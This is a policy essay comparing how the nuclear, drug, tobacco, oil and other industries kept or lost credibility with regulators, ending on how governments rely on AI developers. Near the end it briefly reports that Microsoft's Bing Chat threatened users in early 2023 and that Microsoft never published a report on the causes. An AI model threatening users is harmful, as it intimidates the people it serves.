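The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given safety primary consideration. One NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The regulator had evidently kept some of its old habits after the AEC was divided, even though the division had changed its legal duties.

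The President's Commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. In December 1979, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO became a major force behind better safety, and that self-regulation can be far more effective than people usually assume. He calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation". In his account, each utility had kept to itself before the accident, but afterwards they understood that a badly run plant anywhere could threaten them all.

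*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in about 2010, when it covered 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks inspecting each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. They assessed how the plant's staff performed in simulator exercises and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire experts whom a government agency might not be able to afford.

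INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a private meeting once a year, its president read the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage and interruptions at the plants, could view the grades at INPO's office and charged the sites with the best grades less. The insurer also required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. A utility that left INPO would probably have had trouble keeping its insurance.

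The NRC inspected plants itself and could close them. INPO met with the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and told it about serious problems at particular sites. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme, was much weaker at first because it had no explicit penalties.

INPO showed its power at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't respond adequately, INPO sent more inspectors and letters, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

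By 2010 nuclear plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and collective radiation accident rates had fallen to about a sixth of their 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But it worked alongside the NRC and the insurer throughout this period, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

### The limits of confidential self-policing

INPO gives its assessments only to utility executives and site managers, apart from what it shares with the insurer and the NRC. When it passes lessons on to other plants, it removes the site's name. Confidentiality may make managers more willing to admit mistakes, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from seeing its grade. At Peach Bottom, the executives left more than three years after those inspectors' first report.

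The arrangement can therefore make plants safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe they are safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. It has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Someone who shares those doubts can't settle them by reading INPO's reports.

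Self-policing has worked badly where no regulator enforced it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, the commission's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Other industries may also struggle to copy INPO, although people have proposed similar bodies for AI. Nuclear utilities ran a small number of similar plants at fixed sites, while Tillerson told the Deepwater Horizon commission that oil companies kept moving to new places and using new technology. Oil companies were also more likely than nuclear utilities to worry that inspectors from rival companies would learn their secrets, and wanted assurances that cooperating on safety wouldn't break competition law.

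INPO still has official standing. It helped prepare the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries. But the regulator's role is changing. A 2024 law directed the NRC to make it easier to deploy nuclear technology while maintaining its commitment to safety, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its regulations wholesale, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

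The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) finds that the reforms are making the NRC more efficient but warns that further changes could undermine its independence and public confidence in it. That would also be a problem for INPO, since utilities have had to take INPO's criticism seriously partly because the NRC could shut down their plants.

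## Why do drug companies' data still count when the companies are distrusted?

Americans think poorly of drug companies, but their government relies on the companies' research to decide which medicines are safe and effective. The drug industry was the lowest-rated of 25 US business sectors for two years before improving in 2025, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. More than half of adults still viewed it negatively that year, and Health Populi's *The least positively viewed industries in America are the federal government, pharma* (2025) reports that only the federal government had ratings as bad. Meanwhile, companies funded 80.4% of the studies linked to new drug approvals in 2024, up from 44.6% in 2016, according to MacKenzie's *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study*.

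The FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, can use drug companies' research because it doesn't have to take a company's word for the results. The law sets a standard for the evidence, and FDA staff analyse the data themselves. Doctors usually see only a published article, so they have more reason to care who paid for the research.

### The 1962 law

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* says Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. Thousands of children in other countries were born with missing or shortened limbs after their mothers took the drug. The manufacturer had already sent it to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge, and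 the agency links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

In 1962 Congress unanimously passed amendments that required companies to prove a drug was effective, as well as safe, before selling it, and to report serious side effects afterwards. The FDA re-examined drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

The amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) quotes the definition of this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by experts with suitable training and experience. The definition doesn't require the experts to be independent of the company. A company can therefore run the trials its drug needs to reach the market, but it can't decide what counts as a good enough trial.

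The FDA typically took the law to require at least two randomised trials, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work in each trial, it has only a 1 in 400 chance of appearing to work in both. But if the company could run 20 trials and submit only the best two, the drug would pass 26% of the time, so the rule works only if the agency knows about all the trials.

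### How the FDA checks a company's trials

Some of the checks happen before a trial has results. A company can ask the FDA to agree to the design of an important trial, including what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. Companies must also enter most trials in a public registry, so outsiders can find out about a trial even if the company never publishes it. Both steps make it harder for a company to choose its most flattering result afterwards.

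FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics where trials took place and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted. The agency's reviewers then try to confirm the company's conclusions. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an FDA guide to the process, explains that a medical reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count can repeat the effectiveness analysis with a different group. If the result changes, the reviewer is likely to ask an FDA statistician to reanalyse the data too.

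Reviewers' scepticism can affect what a company is allowed to claim. When the FDA assessed the flu drug Relenza, its reviewers rejected the manufacturer's pooling of results from separate trials and were wary of results from selected subgroups of patients. The agency approved more cautious statements about the drug's benefits than European regulators did.

Regulators elsewhere have relied more on companies' own analyses. The European Medicines Agency can legally demand raw data, but it launched a two-year pilot to test whether reviewing individual patients' data would improve its assessments, according to Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*.

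The FDA also sees many disappointing results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined 142 industry-funded trials of 37 psychiatric and neurological drugs that the agency approved between 2005 and 2014. The FDA judged 75% of the trials positive, 12% equivocal and 13% negative. It knew about the failures when it approved the drugs.

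These checks have weakened in one respect, because the FDA now approves many drugs on fewer trials. The share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials, the main tests of whether a drug works, fell from about 81% in the mid-1990s to about 53% in 2015–2017. By 2024, according to MacKenzie, 69.4% of newly approved products relied on a single study.

Accepting one trial is reasonable for some drugs. A rare disease may have too few patients for two trials, and dying patients may not have time to wait for a second. But reanalysis can only show whether the company drew the right conclusions from the trial it ran, not whether another trial would have produced the same result.

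### What readers didn't learn about Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx reached the US market in 1999. The next year the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) published a Merck trial which found that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. In 2005 the journal's editors announced that the article had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Merck said the heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

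The FDA had received the fuller figures before the article appeared, but it did not add a warning about heart risks to the drug's label until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. ProMarket accuses the company of hiding this risk. The FDA's access to the data therefore did not protect patients quickly, and doctors who relied on the journal had less information than the agency did.

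Some company trials served sales more than science. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites a trial that Merck ran after Vioxx was approved. Merck's chief scientist grouped it with "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

Study 329, a company-sponsored trial of antidepressants, was another case like Vioxx. Researchers who reanalysed its data found serious side effects that the original article had not reported (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*).

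In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to register most trials of approved drugs and report their results publicly. It also gave the FDA more power to order safety studies and label changes once a drug was on sale. Registering trials would not have stopped Merck from choosing a cut-off date, but public results let outsiders check the published article against them.

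Among the 142 trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs, the share that companies registered rose from 64% before the act applied to 100% afterwards. The share with publicly reported results rose from 10% to 100%.

Other counts are less encouraging. *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals* looked at all 413 studies used to evaluate the 37 new drugs approved in 2022, including studies that were still running. Only 165 had finished, and 103 had posted results. For approvals more generally, the average time from the end of a study to public results rose from 682 days in 2016 to 783 in 2023.

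### How large is the funding effect?

The best-known evidence on whether readers should discount industry trials is a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

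Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often.

A reader could not have spotted the difference by looking for bad methods. Industry studies did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, or keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

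The review has some important limits:

- Its authors had moderate confidence in the finding on whether products worked, but low confidence in the finding on overall conclusions.
- Only four papers compared results on harm. The ratio was 1.37, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93, so the review can't settle whether industry studies play down side effects.
- The search for papers ended in 2015, so many of the trials were older than the rules on registration.

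Lundh and colleagues conclude that industry studies have a bias that the standard checks miss. This is plausible, but their comparison can't rule out the more innocent explanation that companies choose to test promising drugs.

Oostrom deals with this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

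Across the study's antidepressant and antipsychotic trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Its chance of showing a statistically significant benefit rose from about 24% to 34%. Companies did tend to test better drugs and to compare them with weaker ones, but neither habit can explain a gap between trials of the same drugs.

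Most of this gap came from which trials companies published. Their trials were similar to the others in length, dose and patients enrolled, but companies were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug did well. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. It was also smaller for trials registered in advance, though other rules and habits were changing at the same time.

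This helps explain why the FDA can use evidence that a doctor should treat more cautiously. Selective publication misleads journal readers most, because the FDA can require a company to submit its unpublished trials. But an agency may still approve too many drugs if it doesn't adjust for any remaining bias. Oostrom estimates that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce psychiatric drug approvals by about 10% and prescriptions by 8–18%. These rough figures assume that regulators and doctors don't already make this adjustment.

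The funding effect may have persisted since the new rules. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with both industry and other funding. However, these trials tested different products, so the gap may partly reflect which products companies chose to test without outside funding.

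### Do doctors discount industry trials?

Researchers have tested this by giving doctors summaries of trials, known as abstracts, and varying the funding information. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor read three abstracts about invented drugs for diabetes, high cholesterol and angina. The trials had high, medium or low rigour. Each abstract listed a drug company as the funder, listed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding. Those that listed a company also disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to it.

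The doctors recognised rigorous trials and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in them, but they marked down industry trials whatever their quality. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash* reports that the odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe a drug were 0.68 times as high when a company had funded the trial as when no funder was listed. If half of the doctors would have prescribed the drug with no funder listed, about 40% would do so after learning of the company's funding. They were only about half as willing to prescribe drugs from industry trials as from NIH trials. They were hardly hostile to the industry, since 76% had received support from it, according to MDedge's *Just say no industry sponsored studies*.

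Tijdink and colleagues got a different result from 395 Dutch psychiatrists. Each read one abstract about an invented antipsychotic. The abstract reported either a success or a failure, and some versions disclosed company funding. Disclosing company funding made almost no difference to how credible the psychiatrists found the results, though they rated the failure 0.81 points more credible than the success on a ten-point scale. When asked directly, they strongly agreed that companies can influence results, but they apparently did not apply this belief to the abstract they read.

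French general practitioners did not react much to funding either. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 doctors one abstract each, drawn from 75 real abstracts of industry-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Each doctor saw a version that omitted the funding source, disclosed it, or disclosed both the funding source and the authors' financial ties.

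| | Kesselheim and colleagues | Tijdink and colleagues | Buffel du Vaure and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 269 US internists | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | 354 French general practitioners |
| Abstracts | Invented, three per reader | Invented, one per reader | Real, one per reader |
| Effect of disclosure on confidence in the results | Odds 0.71 times as high | 0.12 points lower out of 10 | Funding alone: 0.2 points higher out of 10. With authors' ties: 0.4 points lower |
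| 95% confidence interval | 0.51 to 0.98 | 0.47 lower to 0.28 higher | Funding alone: 0.6 lower to 1.0 higher. With authors' ties: 1.3 lower to 0.4 higher |

Differences in study design could explain much of the disagreement. The American doctors saw three abstracts with different funding statements, which made the funding hard to miss. Accounts differ on whether they knew the study was about funding. The Dutch and French doctors each saw only one abstract, so they had nothing to compare it with.

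The content of the abstracts also mattered. The Dutch abstract described a small, unblinded, four-week trial, and psychiatrists rated its credibility below 5 out of 10 on average even when no funding was disclosed. A funding disclosure may have made little difference to those who already doubted the trial. The French doctors may have assumed that a company had paid for a favourable drug trial even when the abstract didn't mention it.

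The results may also conflict less than they seem. A standard conversion turns the American odds ratio of 0.71 into about a fifth of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, that would be a drop of about half a point in the French trial and just under 0.4 points in the Dutch one. Neither trial rules out a drop of that size, and the French researchers designed theirs to detect only a much larger one. Doctors probably discount industry trials somewhat, at least when they notice the funding, but these experiments can't show how much they do so in ordinary practice.

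### "Believe the Data"

The *NEJM* published Kesselheim's study alongside "Believe the Data", an editorial by the journal's editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen. Drazen argued that readers should judge a trial by its design, its analysis and the fairness of its reporting rather than by its funding. He added that patients had taken risks to produce the data, and that "we owe them the courtesy of believing the data" and using it to help others.

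Kesselheim and colleagues shared some of his concern. They thought a study's rigour should matter more than who funded it, and warned that too much scepticism could keep useful results from reaching patients. They mentioned a large, well-designed trial of a widely used class of drugs. Many of one journal's readers would not act on its results, largely because industry had paid for it.

The bioethicist Howard Brody replied that readers can't tell whether a company has reported its results fairly. In *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?* (2012), he wrote that finding what was misleading in a seven-page article might mean reading 8,500 pages of data. He also thought that respect for patients was a separate matter and should start with telling them when a trial's real purpose was marketing.

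*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, also sided with the doctors. A company can choose a weak drug for comparison, leave out side effects or switch to a more flattering measure of success, and the trial will still look rigorous in an abstract.

Drazen's advice suits an FDA reviewer, who can examine the data, better than a doctor who has ten minutes to read an abstract. The doctors may also have been right to discount rigorous industry trials as much as weak ones, because good methods in one trial don't show whether the company withheld others. A doctor should discount a trial less if the company registered all of its trials of the drug and reported every result.

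It is harder to say how large the discount should be. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that a list of industry scandals doesn't show whether bias is more common in industry trials, or by how much. The surgeon David Gorski, writing for Science-Based Medicine, thought the doctors in Kesselheim's study discounted industry trials by about the right amount or slightly too much. He also doubted that NIH funding deserved as much confidence as the doctors gave it.

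Some companies accepted that they had to offer more than reassurance. In May 2012, a group of journal editors and drug companies published ten recommendations for closing the industry's "credibility gap". These included clearer reports of side effects, fuller access to trial protocols, and a guarantee that an article's authors can see all of the study's data (American Medical News, 2012).

### Conflicts of interest on advisory committees

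In 2025 US health officials turned their attention from companies' data to the people who advise the government on it. The FDA often asks committees of outside experts to discuss a drug in public, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. That April its commissioner, Martin Makary, announced that employees of companies the FDA regulates would no longer serve on these committees where the law allowed the agency to exclude them, though they could still attend meetings as members of the public.

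Drug company employees have an obvious stake in how the FDA regulates medicines, so leaving them off its committees may make the committees' advice easier to trust. But the industry representatives on these committees generally had no vote, and everyone knew whom they represented. They could also explain practical problems that academics might overlook, such as how hard a drug would be to manufacture. The change probably has little effect on approvals, because a company still presents its own drug's data to the committee.

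Two months later Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive which vaccines. He said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that replacing everyone was necessary to restore public trust.

Supporters of the dismissal could argue that disclosure doesn't remove bias and that asking members to sit out particular votes isn't enough. An expert who depends on companies for research money may want to stay on good terms with the whole industry, even when voting on a product from a company that has never paid them. If most specialists in a field have similar ties, replacing one or two of them won't bring in a different view.

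Medical organisations and the dismissed members objected that the committee already required members to declare their interests and stay out of votes that affected them. Dismissing everyone also removed people with minor ties or none, and their experience of judging vaccines. Researchers often learn to run vaccine trials by working on company-funded ones, so a strict ban on such ties would leave fewer qualified people to choose from.

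Kennedy's critics have the better argument about how to handle conflicts of interest. A member's ties to a company are a good reason to examine that member's votes, and perhaps to replace the member, but they don't show that the committee's recommendations were wrong. Officials could have checked particular recommendations by asking other experts to review the evidence behind them. They would also need to ask new members about opposing interests, such as income from lawsuits against vaccine makers.

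## What do the industrial histories have in common?

Drug companies have used many of the same tactics as tobacco companies, but governments rely on drug companies' research and try to keep tobacco companies out of health policy. So misconduct alone can't explain which industries lose epistemic authority.

### The Science for Profit Model

The broadest comparison of these tactics comes from Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*. They reviewed 68 works on how companies influence science and its use in policy. Experts had recommended 27 of the works, and the rest came from database searches, bibliographies and web alerts. The team started with six categories from an earlier study of five industries, went through each work line by line, and added a category whenever they found a new tactic. They ended up with 64 tactics in 19 groups, under five broad strategies:

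1. Influence which studies researchers carry out and publish. One trial of the antipsychotic Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names.
2. Influence how people interpret the evidence, for instance by attacking unwelcome studies or reanalysing their data.
3. Spread favourable findings, often through front groups, and keep unfavourable ones hidden.
4. Change the rules that governments follow when they use evidence.
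5. Make the industry seem credible, or conceal its part in the research.

The eight industries were alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, drugs and medical technology, and tobacco.

Changing the rules of evidence is probably the least familiar strategy. In the 1990s tobacco companies unsuccessfully lobbied the European Union to require a relative risk above 2 before it regulated a product, meaning that exposure had to more than double the risk of harm. The relative risk of heart disease from secondhand smoke is about 1.3. If 1,000 of every 100,000 unexposed people developed heart disease, about 1,300 of every 100,000 exposed people would, and the rule would have stopped regulators from acting on the 300 extra cases.

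The model helps explain how an industry can seem more credible than it deserves even if many of its individual studies are sound, but not why an industry loses credibility. Legg and colleagues found 16 of the 19 groups of tactics in the drug industry, compared with 12 in mining and 10 in gambling, yet regulators still use drug companies' trials. The team recorded what companies were trying to achieve, not how officials responded. It also didn't count honest company research, so the model can't show how common these tactics are.

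The publication record for Legg and colleagues lists funding from a Bloomberg Philanthropies project aimed at stopping tobacco organisations, so the researchers may have a stake of their own. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* has since applied the model to the foundation, which Philip Morris International set up in 2017, and recommends testing the model on more cases.

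### Five possible causes of lost authority

The table compares five possible causes across the cases. "Before" means the factor was present before officials stopped relying on the source, and "no" means the histories give no clear sign of it. The nuclear row covers the Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency.

| Case | Proof that it hid what it knew | Rival data | One body for science and lobbying | Broken voluntary promise | Lawsuits opened its files | What officials did |
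|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before | Excluded companies from health policy |
| Leaded petrol | No | Before | Partly | Disputed | No | Stopped relying on industry scientists |
| CFCs | No | Before | No | No, kept it late | No | Kept company engineers as advisers |
| PFAS | Before | Mostly after | No | No | Before | Took action against DuPont |
| Oil, on climate | Mostly after | Before | No | No | After | Used independent scientists |
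| Oil, on drilling | No | At the time | Before | No | No | Criticised API, which kept writing standards |
| Nuclear power | Before | Before | Before | No | No | Split the agency |
| Drugs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Kept using company trials |

Rival data comes closest to a common cause of industries losing their authority. Robert Kehoe's authority on lead lasted about 40 years while nobody else had comparable measurements. Federal regulators stopped relying on the industry's scientists within about a decade of Clair Patterson's 1965 paper. With PFAS, outsiders had little data, and a water utility was still passing on DuPont's assurances in 2000.

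Other industries sometimes supply the rival data or press for it. *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, by Le Menestrel and Rode, describes French oyster growers who supported restrictions on a toxic boat paint, and beekeepers who fought for recognition of evidence against an insecticide. But the paper found that such cases were a minority. Rival data alone isn't enough to end an industry's authority in policy, since governments worked with tobacco companies for decades after accepting independent evidence that smoking causes cancer.

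When there is proof that a company hid what it knew, people who doubted its competence or impartiality begin to doubt its honesty. Governments excluded tobacco companies after such proof emerged, but the lead industry's scientists lost their standing without it, and drug companies kept theirs with regulators despite Vioxx. For oil companies, most of the proof came late. The Harris Poll's *Americans Less Likely to Say 18 of 19 Industries Are Honest* (2013) found that only 4% of Americans would normally believe an oil company's statement, ten years before researchers measured the accuracy of Exxon's climate projections. That figure may reflect the Deepwater Horizon spill as much as climate.

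The Deepwater Horizon commission said it doubted API, the oil industry's trade association, because API combined science with lobbying. INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, avoids this problem. Its head, Jim Ellis, said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that it "legally and philosophically" could not act as an advocate for the industry. Regulators can have similar conflicts. Le Menestrel and Rode note that during the mad cow crisis, Britain's agriculture ministry had to promote farmers' interests while protecting the public from unsafe food.

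The evidence that industries lose authority by breaking promises is weaker. Of these industries, only tobacco clearly broke its promises, and British ministers tolerated this for two decades. A company can also word a promise so that it is hard to break, as DuPont did by making its promise on CFCs depend on "credible research".

Lawsuits mattered mainly because they produced proof of concealment. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) notes that tobacco companies had to hand over about 1.7 million pages in injury cases during the 1980s. Only about 4,000 pages leaked in 1994, but they were sensational. The content of the documents and who got to read them evidently mattered more than the number of pages.

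Based on the table, I think rival data lets officials stop depending on an industry, and proof of deception gives them a reason to exclude it.

Tobacco was the only case with all five factors and the only one that ended in exclusion, but one case can't show which factor mattered most. Governments need medicines, fuel and electricity but not cigarettes, which may explain tobacco's exclusion as well as any of the five factors does.

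### What preserved a hearing

Drug companies' trials still count as evidence because the data can be checked and the FDA has the staff and legal power to check it. The choice of test also matters, as the misleading tar figures for cigarettes showed.

CFC makers benefited from having a substitute available, because governments needed their engineers to replace the old chemicals. Low-tar cigarettes also looked like a substitute, and they helped tobacco companies remain partners with governments for years. When the supposed health benefit turned out to be illusory, that became another reason to distrust the companies.

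Penalties from peers, backed by a regulator and an insurer, worked for nuclear operators. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, began without explicit penalties and showed no such benefit.

API kept its role in writing standards with little help from any of these. Officials may have had no other body ready to do the work. If so, an industry can keep its role even after its credibility has suffered, because officials still depend on it.

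In most of these cases, officials found ways to rely less on the industry's word rather than going back to trusting it. In the Harris Poll, for example, only 10% of Americans said they would normally believe a drug company's statement, but the FDA still uses the companies' data. The engineers who advise on ozone have come closest to keeping real authority, though only on how to replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

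### How long influence outlasts authority

Industries whose products cause slow, hidden harm kept their authority longest. About 40 years passed between the 1953 meeting of tobacco executives and the leaks that destroyed the companies' credibility, and the tobacco control treaty took another decade. DuPont's toxicologists had a warning about Teflon materials in 1961, and the Environmental Protection Agency acted against the company in 2004. Everyone could see the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and the commission on it criticised the American Petroleum Institute less than nine months later.

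Influence often lasted even longer. In 1996, two years after the tobacco leaks, at least three of the ten members of a Canadian expert committee on modifying cigarettes were company scientists, according to Tan and colleagues. The reports of that committee and a later one printed the industry's dissenting opinions directly below the majority's conclusions. API also remained involved. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2025) shows that in June 2025 the board was still recording API's response to a recommendation the board had made after the blowout.

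Research on consumer boycotts suggests one way this happens. Timothy Werner, who studied 203 boycotts with Mary-Hunter McDonnell, told Brooks in *Q&A* that politicians returned more of the targeted companies' donations, and that the companies testified less often at hearings and won fewer government contracts. But McDonnell and Werner's *Into the Dark* found that the companies then spent more on lobbying, and their chief executives gave more of their own money to campaigns. This made their influence harder to see. The parallel with lost epistemic authority is loose, because people boycott companies for many reasons besides dishonesty.

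Companies can also push for procedures that give them influence even if no official believes them. Legg and colleagues describe Philip Morris as the driving force behind the US Information Quality Act, which lets companies challenge the science that agencies use. In the five years after it took effect, the chemical, food and fossil fuel industries used it to contest individual studies.

### Are these cases a fair sample?

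Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a major source of such histories, also began with a selection of hazards and the question of whether earlier action could have prevented harm. Suppose half of all industries use one body for both science and lobbying. About half of the disgraced industries would then do so too, even if the practice had no effect on trust. Detecting an effect would require comparing them with industries that kept their standing.

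Cases where a company behaved well are easier to forget, and a list of scandals would leave them out, along with false alarms. Le Menestrel and Rode describe a case that was both. In 1986, after going bankrupt, the asbestos maker Manville learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer. It labelled the products as possibly carcinogenic despite its lawyers' reluctance, and the company benefited. Nearly five years later, it emerged that the evidence had been too weak to justify the label.

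The surviving records are uneven too. *Who Has Used Internal Company Documents for Biomedical and Public Health Research* (Wieland, Rutkow and colleagues, 2014) found 361 articles based on companies' internal documents. Tobacco accounted for 90% of the articles, and 97% relied on documents from litigation. Legg and colleagues accept that this unevenness affects their own results. They found all 19 groups of tactics in the tobacco industry, where lawsuits had made internal documents public, and warn that missing evidence of a tactic in gambling or mining doesn't show that those companies behaved better.

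The cases are also not independent. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to Kearns and colleagues. Hill & Knowlton, the tobacco companies' public relations firm, later ran a media campaign on dioxin for the chemical industry. DuPont appears in the histories of lead, CFCs and PFAS. Similar conduct in several industries may therefore reflect shared advisers more than a general law about business.

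Public trust has also fallen for reasons unrelated to these scandals. Between 1997 and 2011, oil companies' net rating fell by 55 points and drug companies' by 43, according to a Harris release reprinted by Digital Dealer. But telephone companies' rating fell by 37 points without a comparable scandal over a hazardous product, so much of the drug companies' decline may have had little to do with their science.

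The decline isn't uniform, however. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that average confidence in 14 institutions was 27% in June 2026, but 67% of Americans had confidence in small business. Only 17% had confidence in big business, according to Gallup's full results (2026). These polls also measure the opinions of the public, not of regulators.

Scandals can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. Le Menestrel and Rode argue that scandals weaken the credibility of all privately funded research, including work by companies that honestly want to know the risks. A company could therefore lose its standing even if none of the five causes applies to it.

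A fair sample would start from a list that researchers drew up without knowing how the cases turned out, such as every chemical that an agency reviewed in a given year. It would include false alarms, products that proved safe and companies that disclosed problems early. Researchers would record how often the agency accepted each company's figures without checking them, and repeat the count every few years to see when any company lost standing. They would also need similar access to every company's internal papers, not just those of companies that had been sued. The sample would have to be much larger, because five causes that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and eight cases cover at most a quarter of them.

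## Does the comparison hold for an industry that says its own product is dangerous?

Tobacco, lead and oil companies told governments that their products were safe or that nobody had proved the harm, whereas several AI developers tell governments that their products could be catastrophic. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Officials who learned to distrust the older industries' assurances of safety now have to decide how to judge AI developers' warnings.

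### How governments came to rely on AI developers

AI developers became a main source on frontier risk in 2023. Altman testified to the US Senate that May. In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and in November Britain hosted governments and developers at the first global AI summit. Between the commitments and the summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the open letter's warning in a speech. Seconds later she praised the American companies' voluntary rules, according to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

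Governments rely on developers mainly because developers control access. They work with new models before outsiders can, and they decide how much to say when one misbehaves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A public report would have helped other researchers, but writing one was not in the company's interest.

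The US government can check some of this. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates some companies' models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. But the centre began as a place for companies to submit models voluntarily.

### What studies of industry influence have found

Wei and colleagues ran 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, mostly in the United States, and asked how companies were trying to influence US policy. They didn't approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

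| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
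| Media capture | Influencing officials through the press | 7 |

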